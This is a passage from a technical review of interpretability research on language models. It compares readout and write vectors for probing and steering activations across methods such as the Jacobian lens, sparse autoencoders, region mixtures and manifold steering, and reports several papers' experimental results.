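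In practice, the covariance often has no usable inverse. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" have noticeable probability, the unembedding vectors of the likely tokens don't vary in gender, and no step can move φ(h) in the gender direction. The algorithm therefore solves (Cov[γ | h] + αI)v = β, takes a small step along v and repeats. With a very large α, v points along β and the method becomes ordinary steering.

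Park and colleagues tested four concepts in Gemma-3-4B, including verb⇒past and English⇒French, and also steered MetaCLIP-2. Their probes were mean differences, computed in either primal or dual coordinates. Ordinary and dual steering both reached the target concept, but dual steering consistently kept three quantities more stable: the total probability of the word pairs, the distribution over everything other than the target concept, and the ranking of those other outputs. In one prompt ending with "to build and", they steered towards verbs such as "maintains". Halfway through, ordinary steering had given a lot of probability to "to", whereas dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". The stable rankings are more independent evidence than the low divergence, which is roughly what one would expect from a method that minimises a divergence.

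Ordinary steering sometimes worked well too, typically when it used the mean difference in primal coordinates. That vector is a displacement between activations, so it can be added to an activation without a type mismatch. Even then, steering could change the ranking of other tokens a lot.

All of this applies to the final activation. Most steering happens many layers earlier, and Park and colleagues leave the extension to future work.

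### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how an activation at an intermediate layer affects the final activations at the same and later positions in the text. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write it as

J = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t ],

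where the average runs over texts, positions t and positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, a researcher multiplies it by J and applies the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax. Apart from the learned gains in the normalisation, this ranks the tokens by the score (Jᵀγ_y)·h. The *token vector* Jᵀγ_y is thus a readout vector for token y at that layer. Estimating J requires some ordinary text but no labels.

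Gurnee and colleagues interpret the top tokens as the ones the model is disposed to say. They also approximate activations as sparse sums of token vectors with non-negative weights. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that these sums never account for more than a tenth of the activations' variance.

Researchers also use the token vectors for steering. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) add a word's vector to the activations to make the model more likely to produce that word. To swap one concept for another, they add the difference between their vectors, such as elephant minus dog. The readout vector and the write vector are the same, as in the strong claim.

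Whether adding a token vector to an activation is justified depends on the coordinates. Murphy and Brostow point out that under a change of coordinates h → Ah, the token vector Jᵀγ_y becomes A⁻ᵀJᵀγ_y, as a readout vector should. Adding it to an activation amounts to choosing the ordinary inner product of the stored coordinates. Among all steps of a given length in those coordinates, the one along Jᵀγ_y raises the average score of token y fastest. To first order, this step also changes the score of any other token x in proportion to the dot product of the two token vectors. If "dog" and "puppy" have similar vectors, a step that raises the score of "dog" also raises the score of "puppy".

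Their experiments suggest that the stored coordinates are less arbitrary than the algebra allows. They fitted maps between the token vectors of different language models and used them to transfer steering vectors for words left out of the fit. A rotation achieved 92 per cent of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. The only linear changes of coordinates that preserve the angles between token vectors are rotations up to scale, so separately trained models seem to arrive at similar angles. In one demonstration, they rotated the elephant-minus-dog vector from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, which then answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog. This is good evidence that token vectors have causal effects, but it doesn't show whether another direction would have fewer side effects.

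Yan and colleagues offer a statistical interpretation of J. Let y be the average of the final activations from the current position onwards. If the activations h at the earlier layer follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and y is a smooth function of h, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

J = Cov(y, h)Σ⁻¹.

This is the least-squares matrix for predicting y from h. In this case the token vector is Σ⁻¹Cov(h, γ_y·y), which has the same form as the Fisher discriminant. It is a filter, and Haufe and colleagues' conversion would turn it into a different vector, the pattern Cov(h, γ_y·y). So even if the statistical interpretation is right, it supports using the token vector more for readout than for writing.

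When the activations aren't Gaussian, the average Jacobian and the regression can differ greatly. Suppose h is a single number that is nearly always close to −2 or 2, and the later layers compute tanh(5h). The output is close to −1 or 1, so the best regression slope is about 0.5. But the function is almost flat near both −2 and 2, so the average Jacobian is close to zero. This correctly predicts that small changes to h have hardly any effect, but not that moving h from −2 to 2 changes the output from about −1 to about 1. Yan and colleagues found that the approximation's errors in Qwen3-8B shrank towards the output. Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument more generally, because a few coordinates of transformer activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

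### What averaging over contexts loses

A single Jacobian describes one activation in one text. Averaging many Jacobians keeps the effects they share and lets the others cancel. If a push along some direction raises the score of "salt" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the Jacobian lens would not detect the direction, even though it matters in every context.

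Ostrow and colleagues break the loss down into factors. For a direction v of length one,

‖Jv‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c.

The factor a is the average size of the effect that a push along v has on the final activations. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the share of this size that remains after averaging the effect over later positions within a text, and the context coherence ρ_c is the share of that result that remains after also averaging over texts. Both lie between 0 and 1. The topic of a document affects many later tokens in much the same way, so it should have higher lag coherence than word class, which changes from one word to the next. A text that announces "today is opposite day" changes how the model should process other statements, which lowers context coherence.

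The paper tests this in two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence came from three independent hidden states, which varied in how long they lasted, how fast they cycled and how often their encoding flipped. The averaged Jacobian ranked the hidden states in the predicted order, with few exceptions. Results were noisier in the tests where the encoding flipped, and the hidden states differed less in context coherence in the trained transformers than the theory predicted. The paper acknowledges that these are toy models, but the factorisation holds for any model.

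None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. A direction with a strong and consistent effect may account for almost none of the variance, which could explain why the token vectors account for so little of it.

Some of the loss is avoidable. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. On Qwen3-8B, they rebuilt the lens from only the largest 20 per cent and measured how widely the expected intermediate concepts appeared in its top-ten lists. The average over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the largest 1 per cent, it fell to 16.5. They describe the work as unfinished.

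### Semantic and lexical reference frames

If reading and writing need different vectors, a frame can be defined with both. *SemRF* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) does this with a set of anchors, which can be tokens. The columns of a matrix E are the vectors that write the anchors into an activation, and the columns of a second matrix U read them. The frame is sound if UᵀE is close to the identity matrix, meaning that writing one unit of an anchor raises its own score by about one and barely changes the others.

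Suppose the readout vectors of "good" and "great" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the readout vector of "good" to an activation raises both scores by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the score of "good" by 1 and leaves that of "great" unchanged. This second vector is the column of E for "good", and it is 45 degrees away from the readout vector of "good".

The paper also bounds the error. If h = Ec + r, where c contains the true anchor coordinates and r is the part of the activation that the anchors can't express, then

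‖Uᵀh − c‖ ≤ ε‖c‖ + ‖U‖‖r‖,

where ε is the size of UᵀE − I. Researchers can check both terms before they interpret a change in the scores as a change in what the model represents. This is a careful version of the weak claim, with one frame, two sets of vectors and a test of whether they fit together. It does, however, use the same anchors at every layer.

The same four researchers drop that restriction in a later paper, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*. They compute a new frame for each activation from its own Jacobian J, which includes the final normalisation. The readout vector for token y is the gradient of its score relative to the average token,

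b_y = Jᵀ(γ_y − γ̄),

where γ̄ is the mean unembedding vector. The write vector, which they call the lexical basis vector, is

s_y = J⁺W⁺e_y.

Here W is the unembedding matrix, e_y has a 1 for token y and 0 for every other token, and the superscript plus denotes the pseudo-inverse. W⁺e_y is the final activation that comes closest to raising the score of y alone, and multiplying it by J⁺ gives the smallest change at the earlier layer that comes closest to producing that activation.

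Writing out the pseudo-inverse relates this to the causal inner product. When the columns of W are independent, W⁺e_y = (WᵀW)⁻¹γ_y. If the unembedding vectors also average to zero, WᵀW is a multiple of Cov(γ), and at the last layer the lexical basis gives the same direction as Park and colleagues' conversion from 2023. The methods can then be compared by how they get from a readout vector to a write vector:

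| Method | What researchers estimate | Readout vector | Write vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inner product | Covariance of the unembedding vectors | w, from word pairs | Cov(γ)⁻¹w |
| Dual steering | The same covariance, weighted by the current prediction | β, from a probe | Cov[γ \| h]⁻¹β, updated at each step |
| Jacobian lens | One average Jacobian per layer | Jᵀγ_y | Jᵀγ_y |
| Lexical reference frame | A separate Jacobian for each activation | Jᵀ(γ_y − γ̄) | J⁺W⁺e_y |

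Only the Jacobian lens, as Murphy and Brostow use it, adds the readout vector without converting it.

Gu and colleagues tested the frames on SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. They first measured how much a token's readout vector changes between contexts. If κ is the average cosine between one token's readout vectors in different texts, no fixed vector can have an average cosine above √κ with them. Halfway through the models, this limit was 0.30 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 for OLMo3-7B. At that depth in OLMo3-7B, the Jacobian lens was off by an average of 77 degrees.

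The complete Jacobian of the model is not very informative for reading activations, because its reading of any activation is simply the model's output. Gu and colleagues therefore also define frames that need less computation because they leave out part of what the model does after the chosen layer. One of these frames lets the current token attend to earlier tokens but stops the earlier tokens from exchanging information after that layer. At mid-depth in both models, its readout vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones, and its predictions differed from the output by an average of 0.16 and 0.15 nats in the two models. The Jacobian lens differed by 7.5 and 6.2 nats, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the lens averages over future positions and isn't designed to predict the immediate next token.

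Their steering test directly compares reading and writing directions. At a single position, they tried to make the second most likely token the most likely one. They moved the activation along either the difference between the two tokens' readout vectors or the difference between their basis vectors. They increased the step until the prediction flipped, then measured how much the other tokens had changed. The results below are averages over layers, with SmolLM3-3B first and OLMo3-7B second.

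| Direction of the step | Predictions flipped | Change in other tokens (nats) | Flipped with a change below 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of Jacobian-lens vectors | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.37, 0.32 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| Difference of readout vectors | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.63, 0.67 |
| Difference of basis vectors | 0.90, 0.97 | 0.11, 0.06 | 0.73, 0.85 |

Both local directions usually flipped the prediction, but the readout difference disturbed the other tokens two to three times as much as the basis vectors did. In SmolLM3-3B the basis vectors flipped slightly fewer predictions, and missing some hard cases could have lowered their average side effect. This can't be the main explanation, because in OLMo3-7B both directions flipped 97 per cent of predictions and the gap in side effects was even larger. These results are strong evidence against using one vector for both readout and intervention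 in the stored coordinates, at least when the aim is to change a single token.

In the same paper, the dot product of an activation with its own local readout vector had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.02 with the score that the model eventually gave the token. The readout vector is a gradient, so it describes how the score would respond to a small change in the activation, not the score's current value. To find that value, Gu and colleagues have to run the activation through the remaining layers. Their frame therefore supplies good write vectors but no linear probe. It also can't supply a fixed vector for a weight edit, because it changes with each activation.

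Geometries fitted to activations predicted output changes poorly in a related test. The researchers replaced one activation with another from the same layer and measured how much the output changed. The distance between the two activations after whitening had rank correlations of only 0.08 and 0.03 with this change. Ordinary cosine distance reached 0.27 and 0.28, and the divergence between the two readings in the frame that takes less compute reached 0.94 and 0.95. That frame's success is not surprising, because it repeats most of the model's remaining computation. The failure of whitened distance is more informative, because it confirms that typical variation in activations is a poor guide to how strongly the output will respond.

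### Concepts that no single token names

Every geometry described so far gets its meaning from individual tokens, but many concepts don't correspond to a single token. The causal inner product requires pairs of words that differ only in the concept, and it assumes that the chosen word reveals the concept's value. This works for gender and verb tense. Sentiment is harder, because a favourable review can continue for many tokens without a word of praise. Averaging the token vectors of "excellent", "superb" and similar words might only give a direction for using those words.

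A more basic problem is that single-token readouts can be ambiguous when a name or phrase spans several tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence that described a black hole without naming it and asked for the name of its boundary, the event horizon. At one layer, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, which didn't show whether the model was representing a black hole or, say, black coffee. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would get the same vector.

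Their method, Concept Lens, starts from the tokens that the Jacobian lens ranks highly and has the model complete them into candidate phrases. It then computes a vector for each candidate. The model reads a fixed prompt that contains the phrase, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris, and the method averages the activations on that sentence after subtracting what is typical for each position. The resulting vector v_C is a displacement. To score a candidate against an activation h, the method compares their effects on the output, Jv_C and Jh. Ignoring normalisation, the score is

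(Jv_C)·(Jh) = (JᵀJv_C)·h,

so the readout vector is JᵀJv_C. The Jacobian lens starts from a readout vector and reuses it for writing. Concept Lens starts from a write vector and converts it into a readout with a matrix taken from the model's own computation.

To check that the vectors identify the right concept, Gong and colleagues split words that normally form a single token into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". From the pieces alone, the method recovered the original word's token vector among 500 candidates in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases. Averaging the pieces' vectors, or using only the first, succeeded in at most 66.8 per cent. On 2,400 prompts that hint at a phrase without naming it, Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens placed the right phrase in its top ten 36.6 per cent of the time, averaged over five models, compared with 21.7 per cent for Template Lens, which uses a prepared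 list of concepts. The main difficulty was proposing the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in at least 80 per cent of cases for every model. They also replaced one concept's vector with another's while the model was running, and its answers shifted towards ones associated with the new concept.

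## Coordinates fitted to the distribution of activations

Methods that start from the vocabulary have trouble finding concepts that no word or phrase names. Researchers can instead collect activations from a large body of text and look for structure without deciding in advance what it should mean. Whitening, the simplest version of this approach, describes all the activations with one covariance matrix. With millions of activations, researchers can also fit thousands of separate directions or regions, or trace the curve along which activations move as a concept changes.

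### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a long list of numbers, most of which are zero. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) writes it as

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d z + b_d,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h. The list z is much longer than h, and each of its entries is called a *feature*. Training minimises

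‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ |z_j|,

in the form given by *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero.

Row j of the encoder matrix W_e is a readout vector w_j, because feature j depends on the activation only through w_j·h. Column j of the decoder matrix W_d is a write vector v_j, because raising feature j by one adds v_j to the reconstruction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a set of linear probes without known labels and the decoder as generative, so it takes its steering vectors from the decoder.

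A feature's readout and write vectors differ whenever features overlap. Suppose two features have write vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An activation with an amount a of the first and b of the second is (a + 0.6b, 0.8b). Reading the first feature with its write vector gives a + 0.6b, which mixes the two. The readout vector (1, −0.75), which is 37 degrees from the write vector, gives exactly a. With more features than dimensions, readout vectors cannot cancel every overlap, because the rank of W_eW_d is too low for it to be the identity matrix. The bias and the ReLU compensate by setting small scores to zero, which works as long as few features are active at once.

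Decoder columns are also closely related to Haufe and colleagues' patterns. Implementations often fix the length of each column v_j at one. At a minimum of the loss, the reconstruction error is then uncorrelated with feature j in every direction except v_j, so v_j points in the direction of the feature's pattern, computed after subtracting from the activations what the other features explain.

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The label describes what the encoder row detects, but steering with the decoder column may have a different effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a case where the label named a regime of activations rather than a causal axis. However, the steps in that experiment were very large. For a Qwen model, they included −1,000 times a unit decoder column, while activations on generated text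 had an average length of about 840. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares autoencoders across several model sizes and architectures and also emphasizes the gap between how interpretable features are and how useful they are for steering.

### Reconstruction error

The autoencoder never reconstructs the activation perfectly, so h = ĥ + ε with some error ε. One way to change feature j by δ is to edit z and put the decoder's output back into the model, which gives ĥ + δv_j. Another is to add δv_j to the original activation, which gives ĥ + ε + δv_j and so keeps the part that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

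The difference can be larger than the intended edit. If an activation has length 10 and the error makes up a tenth of its squared length, the error has length about 3.2. With an intended step of length 2 orthogonal to the error, the first method moves the activation by about 3.7, mostly by removing ε. The first method would change the model's behaviour even with δ set to zero.

Adding the step avoids this loss, but the error can still affect the direction of a step computed from the features. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers an image model by amplifying all active features, decoding the result and subtracting the unamplified reconstruction. The constant offset cancels, so the step is proportional to ĥ minus that offset. The step omits anything in ε, so the paper's guarantee of faithfulness depends on the reconstruction error.

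The loss also measures error as Euclidean distance in the stored coordinates. If a few coordinates have extreme values, as in many transformers, reproducing them can lower the loss more than reproducing smaller differences that matter more to the output.

### Gaussian regions with local coordinates

A sparse autoencoder uses the same directions everywhere in activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space into regions and give each its own directions. Their model, a *mixture of factor analysers*, assumes that an activation in region k has the form

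h = μ_k + V_k z + noise.

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of V_k are its local write vectors, and z contains the local coordinates. The noise is independent across the stored coordinates, and all regions share its diagonal covariance Ψ. Each region is therefore a Gaussian with covariance C_k = V_kV_kᵀ + Ψ.

They fitted each mixture by clustering a sample of activations to place the centres, then adjusting all the parameters by gradient descent to maximise the probability of the observed activations. They used 100 million activations for each mixture, at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions.

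Reading an activation takes two steps. Bayes' theorem first gives the probability that h belongs to each region, which they call the region's *responsibility*. The local coordinates within region k are then

ẑ = V_kᵀC_k⁻¹(h − μ_k).

(They write this in a different but equivalent form.) A local coordinate with write vector v therefore has readout vector C_k⁻¹v. This is the same conversion as between the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant, but it uses the covariance of one region instead of the whole dataset. Whitening with C_k makes the write and readout vectors equal inside region k, but each region generally needs its own whitening.

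The columns of V_k have no fixed meaning, because rotating them among themselves leaves C_k unchanged. Shafran and colleagues therefore analyse the local subspace as a whole, though single columns can appear meaningful. In one region for film genres, moving activations towards the centre promoted tokens such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One column promoted "fantasy" and "RPG", and another promoted "detective" and "espionage".

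They tested the geometry on a benchmark that measures whether an intervention can isolate one variable in the model's computation and change the answer accordingly. The four variables are an entity's continent, language and country, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The results are accuracies in per cent. "Masking" selects coordinates using labelled data, and DAS (distributed alignment search) trains a subspace directly so that interventions on it succeed.

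| Model and variable | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
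| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder on every variable and came close to DAS on most entity attributes. However, Shafran and colleagues fitted these mixtures to the benchmark's training examples, which may have improved the results, and used labels to choose which centres and columns to intervene on.

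In a further test on Gemma-2-2B, allowing only the centres hardly changed accuracy on the entity attributes but reduced accuracy on the answer position from 80 to 39 per cent. The region is evidently enough for an entity's continent, whereas the position of the right answer depends on variation within a region.

For steering, they moved the activation part of the way to a centre:

h → (1 − α)h + αμ_k.

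The steering benchmark used 250 randomly chosen centres. The model continued "I think that" while being steered towards each one, and another model rated the text for fluency and for how well it matched the description of the region. On Gemma-2-2B, the median score for the centres was roughly twice that for sparse-autoencoder features. On Llama-3.1-8B it was about a third higher, except at one of the two layers. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher than both. Each method steered towards its own set of concepts, so the scores partly reflect how well the descriptions fit. The local directions were not benchmarked this way, and the evidence for steering with them is limited to examples like the film genres.

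Adding the displacement α(μ_k − h) to the current activation h gives (1 − α)(h + βμ_k), with β = α/(1 − α). Both models use RMSNorm, which removes overall scale, so the next layer receives practically the same input as if the fixed vector βμ_k had been added, even though the displacement depends on h. The two interventions differ in later layers, because the factor 1 − α makes the stream smaller relative to what subsequent layers add to it. At α = 0.5, their outputs count twice as much.

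### An exact readout without a write vector

Regions approximate a curved shape by many flat pieces. To see what curvature does to readout and steering, consider a concept with a numerical value t whose activations are

h(t) = (t, cos t, sin t).

This curve is a helix. The readout vector w = (1, 0, 0) gives w·h = t exactly, for every t. To raise the value by δ, the activation has to move by

(δ, cos(t + δ) − cos t, sin(t + δ) − sin t).

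This displacement depends on t unless δ is a whole number of turns. For half a turn (δ = π), it is (π, −2, 0) at t = 0 and (π, 2, 0) at t = π, so no fixed write vector is correct at both points.

Suppose a researcher steers with the readout vector anyway and adds (π, 0, 0) to h(0) = (0, 1, 0). The result is (π, 1, 0), while the correct activation is (π, −1, 0). The probe gives both a score of π, but the steered activation lies 2 units from the nearest point on the helix, a distance equal to the helix's full width.

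The mean difference is the average of the correct displacements over starting points spread evenly around the circle, which is (δ, 0, 0). This is parallel to the readout vector, as the strong claim requires, but adding either vector takes the activation off the curve. Comparing a readout vector with a mean difference therefore can't reveal this kind of failure.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that control robots. A linear probe depends on only a few directions, so the path of the activations can take any shape in the others without affecting the probe's accuracy. In one model, even a single number, the distance from the gripper to an object, had one readout vector below 15 centimetres and another above, with a cosine of 0.04 between them. Erasing 32 directions that carried the long-range distance reduced its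 R² from 0.84 to nearly zero, while the R² for short distances remained at 0.71.

### Steering along a curve

Language models have curves of this kind too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work on a helix that represents numbers, and studies several other curves. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that sparse autoencoders "shatter" such shapes. Its example is a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". The autoencoder features that reconstruct the curve have labels like "Words beginning with or containing the prefix 'Port'", none of which refer to rhyme.

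In their main example, Wurgaft and colleagues ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They take the activations at layer 28, reduce them to 64 dimensions, and average them for each correct answer. A smooth curve through the seven averages is the *activation manifold*. For each correct answer, they also average the model's predicted probabilities for the seven days and for all other tokens combined. They take square roots of the probabilities so that ordinary distance is suitable for comparing distributions, then fit a second curve, the *behaviour manifold*. Both curves are closed loops with the days in order.

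Let s(u) be the point on the activation manifold with coordinate u. To read an activation on the curve, one finds its u. Steering from h₀ to h₁ means replacing the activation with points along a path, and the two options are

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁),

with t going from 0 to 1. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the curved path shifted probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Straight paths made probability jump between days that are not adjacent, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

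An idealised example shows why. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre. If the later layers score each day by a dot product with its position, the differences between the days' scores at this midpoint are 22 per cent of what they would be at the point on the circle in the same direction. The prediction spreads out over the days, and other tokens can become more likely than the days. The midpoint of the arc, between Tuesday and Wednesday, is at the full radius, so it avoids this problem. The straight midpoint between "Paris" and "Berlin" in Park and colleagues' softmax geometry had the same problem.

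Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural a path is by averaging the distance between the model's predictions and the behaviour manifold. For weekdays, this distance was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. The ratio was similar for months, letters of the alphabet and ages, and the curved path reduced the distance by a factor of 2.8 on average. They then reversed the procedure, searching for activations that make the predictions follow the behaviour manifold. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation manifold with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24, so the geometries of the two manifolds are related but far from identical.

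These experiments are good evidence that the curve matters causally. But both paths end at nearly the same activation, so a researcher who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" gains little from following the curve. Under the measure used, an even split between Monday and Thursday is also unnatural, although somebody might want that result. All the concepts tested have a known order and appear directly in the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues say that concepts like refusal or sycophancy remain to be tested.

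The paper describes each kind of steering as the shortest path under an inner product that can vary from point to point. The inner product for the activation manifold assigns greater length to steps where activations are rare. At each point it is a multiple of the ordinary inner product, so it changes lengths but not angles. For a very small step, it would therefore convert a readout vector into a parallel write vector, and steering with it differs from ordinary steering only over longer distances. The inner product based on behaviour uses a Jacobian and can change the direction of even the smallest step.

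Overlap between concept directions, like curvature, can make a fixed vector work on some inputs and fail on others. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction, but allow the directions to overlap. For one input, the ideal displacement leads from the current activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A vector averaged over many inputs differs from this ideal, and the difference adds a mixture of other concepts. The same difference can help on one input and hinder on another, depending on which concepts the ideal displacement combines. Gao, Zhang and colleagues argue that a researcher can estimate the size of the difference but can't tell from the displacement alone whether it will help. Uneven steering is therefore weak evidence of curvature unless someone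 has also measured the curvature.

### Elements and their roles

Word order causes another problem for fixed vectors. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" as the sum of one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine each element, or *filler*, with a *role* such as subject or object. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates an activation as

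h ≈ L(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are vectors for a filler and its role. The tensor product fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ is the matrix of all products of their entries, and L is a linear map that turns the sum of these matrices into an activation. The researchers choose the set of roles by hand, then fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, L and b to minimise the squared difference from the network's activations.

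To replace filler f with f′ in role r, they add

L(f′ ⊗ r) − L(f ⊗ r) = L((f′ − f) ⊗ r).

The write vector for replacing one word with another depends on the word's role but not on the other words. In an example from the paper, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles are two positions, each with its own coordinate, so "CA" is (3, 1). Replacing C with B adds (−1, 0) in the first position and (0, −1) in the second. These write vectors are orthogonal even though the replacement is the same.

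Reading a filler back out is also linear, and it is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent. If the role vectors overlap, the readout must cancel the other roles, as the readout vector (1, −0.75) cancelled the second feature in the autoencoder example.

The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. Approximating its activations required a more complicated scheme in which every token carries information about itself and all earlier tokens. McCoy and colleagues fitted one approximation for each of 25 layers. When they substituted the approximation for the model's activations on the part of the prompt that varied, accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original.

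They then tried 31 kinds of change, with 100 examples of each, and reported an average success rate of 90.3 per cent. For example, changing 3 to 8 in "-2 + 3 * -4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2 per cent.

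These changes are much more extensive than adding one vector. To change a word, the researchers edited its representation at that token and at every later token that contains information about it, using a separate vector for each role and layer. Editing only the token itself worked almost as well for replacing a filler, but much less well for changing a role.

DISCOVER can also predict vectors for combinations missing from its training data. The researchers withheld some pairs of fillers and roles during fitting, and the approximation still performed well above a chance baseline on those pairs for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. This supports the claim that fillers and roles are separate parts of the representation. The evidence is stronger for writing than for reading, because the GPT-OSS experiments compute a representation from a known text and don't test whether a probe could recover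 the fillers from an unknown activation.

### Which vectors could go into a weight matrix

A weight matrix processes every input the same way. A rank-one edit h → h + (w·h)v therefore needs a readout vector w and a write vector v that are valid for all inputs, or at least harmless where they don't apply.

| Geometry | Readout | Write | Global or local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Encoder row, bias and ReLU | Decoder column | Global |
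| Mixture, choice of region | Responsibility | Step towards the centre | The centre is a global vector |
| Mixture, position within a region | C_k⁻¹v | v | Local to the region |
| Activation manifold | Coordinate u on the curve | Point s(u) | Local, changes along the curve |
| DISCOVER | Linear, if the roles are independent | L((f′ − f) ⊗ r) | Global for a given layer, role and replacement |

The sparse autoencoder is the best candidate because it supplies both an encoder vector w and a decoder vector v for every feature. However, a matrix can't include the encoder's ReLU. If w·h is 0.3 and the bias is −0.5, the feature is off, but the rank-one edit still adds 0.3v. Over thousands of inputs without the concept, these small additions can add up to a side effect.

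The choice of region has a similar limitation. The centre μ_k is a fixed vector, but the responsibility is not a linear function of h. The log odds between two regions are linear in h only if the regions have the same covariance. Otherwise they are quadratic, although some quadratic readouts can be folded into weights. The local directions within a region are less suitable for weight editing, because a weight matrix would also apply them in every other region.

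For DISCOVER, a weight edit would need a readout vector that gives 1 when the old filler occupies the role and 0 otherwise. Such a vector exists if the vectors for all filler-role pairs are linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more pairs than dimensions. McCoy and colleagues changed only activations, so whether these vectors would work for weight edits is an open question.

A weight edit can sometimes move activations along a curve even though the curve has no global write vector. On the helix, rotating the last two coordinates by an angle δ and adding δ to the first takes every h(t) exactly to h(t + δ). This edit needs only a fixed bias and a fixed matrix that differs from the identity by a rank-two matrix. It works because the helix has the same shape at every point. A fitted loop of weekdays is only roughly circular, so a rotation would move its activations only approximately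 to the right places. For an irregular curve, there may be no such matrix.

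## Whether the best readout is also the best intervention

A probe that separates favourable from unfavourable reviews shows that the activations carry information about sentiment, but not that the model uses it. If the probe's vector w also works as a write vector, raising w·h should make the output more favourable. This is a causal claim, which an experiment could refute even if the probe were highly accurate on new reviews.

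The score would also predict the dose. To move a score from s to a target c by adding αv, a researcher needs

α = (c − s) / (w·v),

which is just c − s if v = w and w has length one. An activation that scores −1.5 would need a step of 3.5 to reach a target of 2. The formula gives a number for any v with w·v > 0, but the number is only useful if reaching the target score really changes the text. Sadeghi and Becker mention two methods that steer along a probe's own direction and compute the strength for each token in closed form.

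Someone who monitors a model could also correct a fault with the vector that detected it. This benefit doesn't strictly depend on the strong claim, because one vector can detect the fault and another can correct it. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on 4,000 factual questions. A probe flagged questions that the model probably couldn't answer correctly, and they added a mean difference only on those questions to push the model towards "I don't know". This turned more uncertain errors (wrong answers that the model rarely repeats when asked again) into abstentions than steering on every question did at a strength that lost as many correct answers. Abstentions on these errors rose by 29 percentage points with selective steering against 25 with steering on every question in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma. However, flagging questions by the entropy of the model's first answer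 token worked about as well overall, so the benefit may not require a probe.

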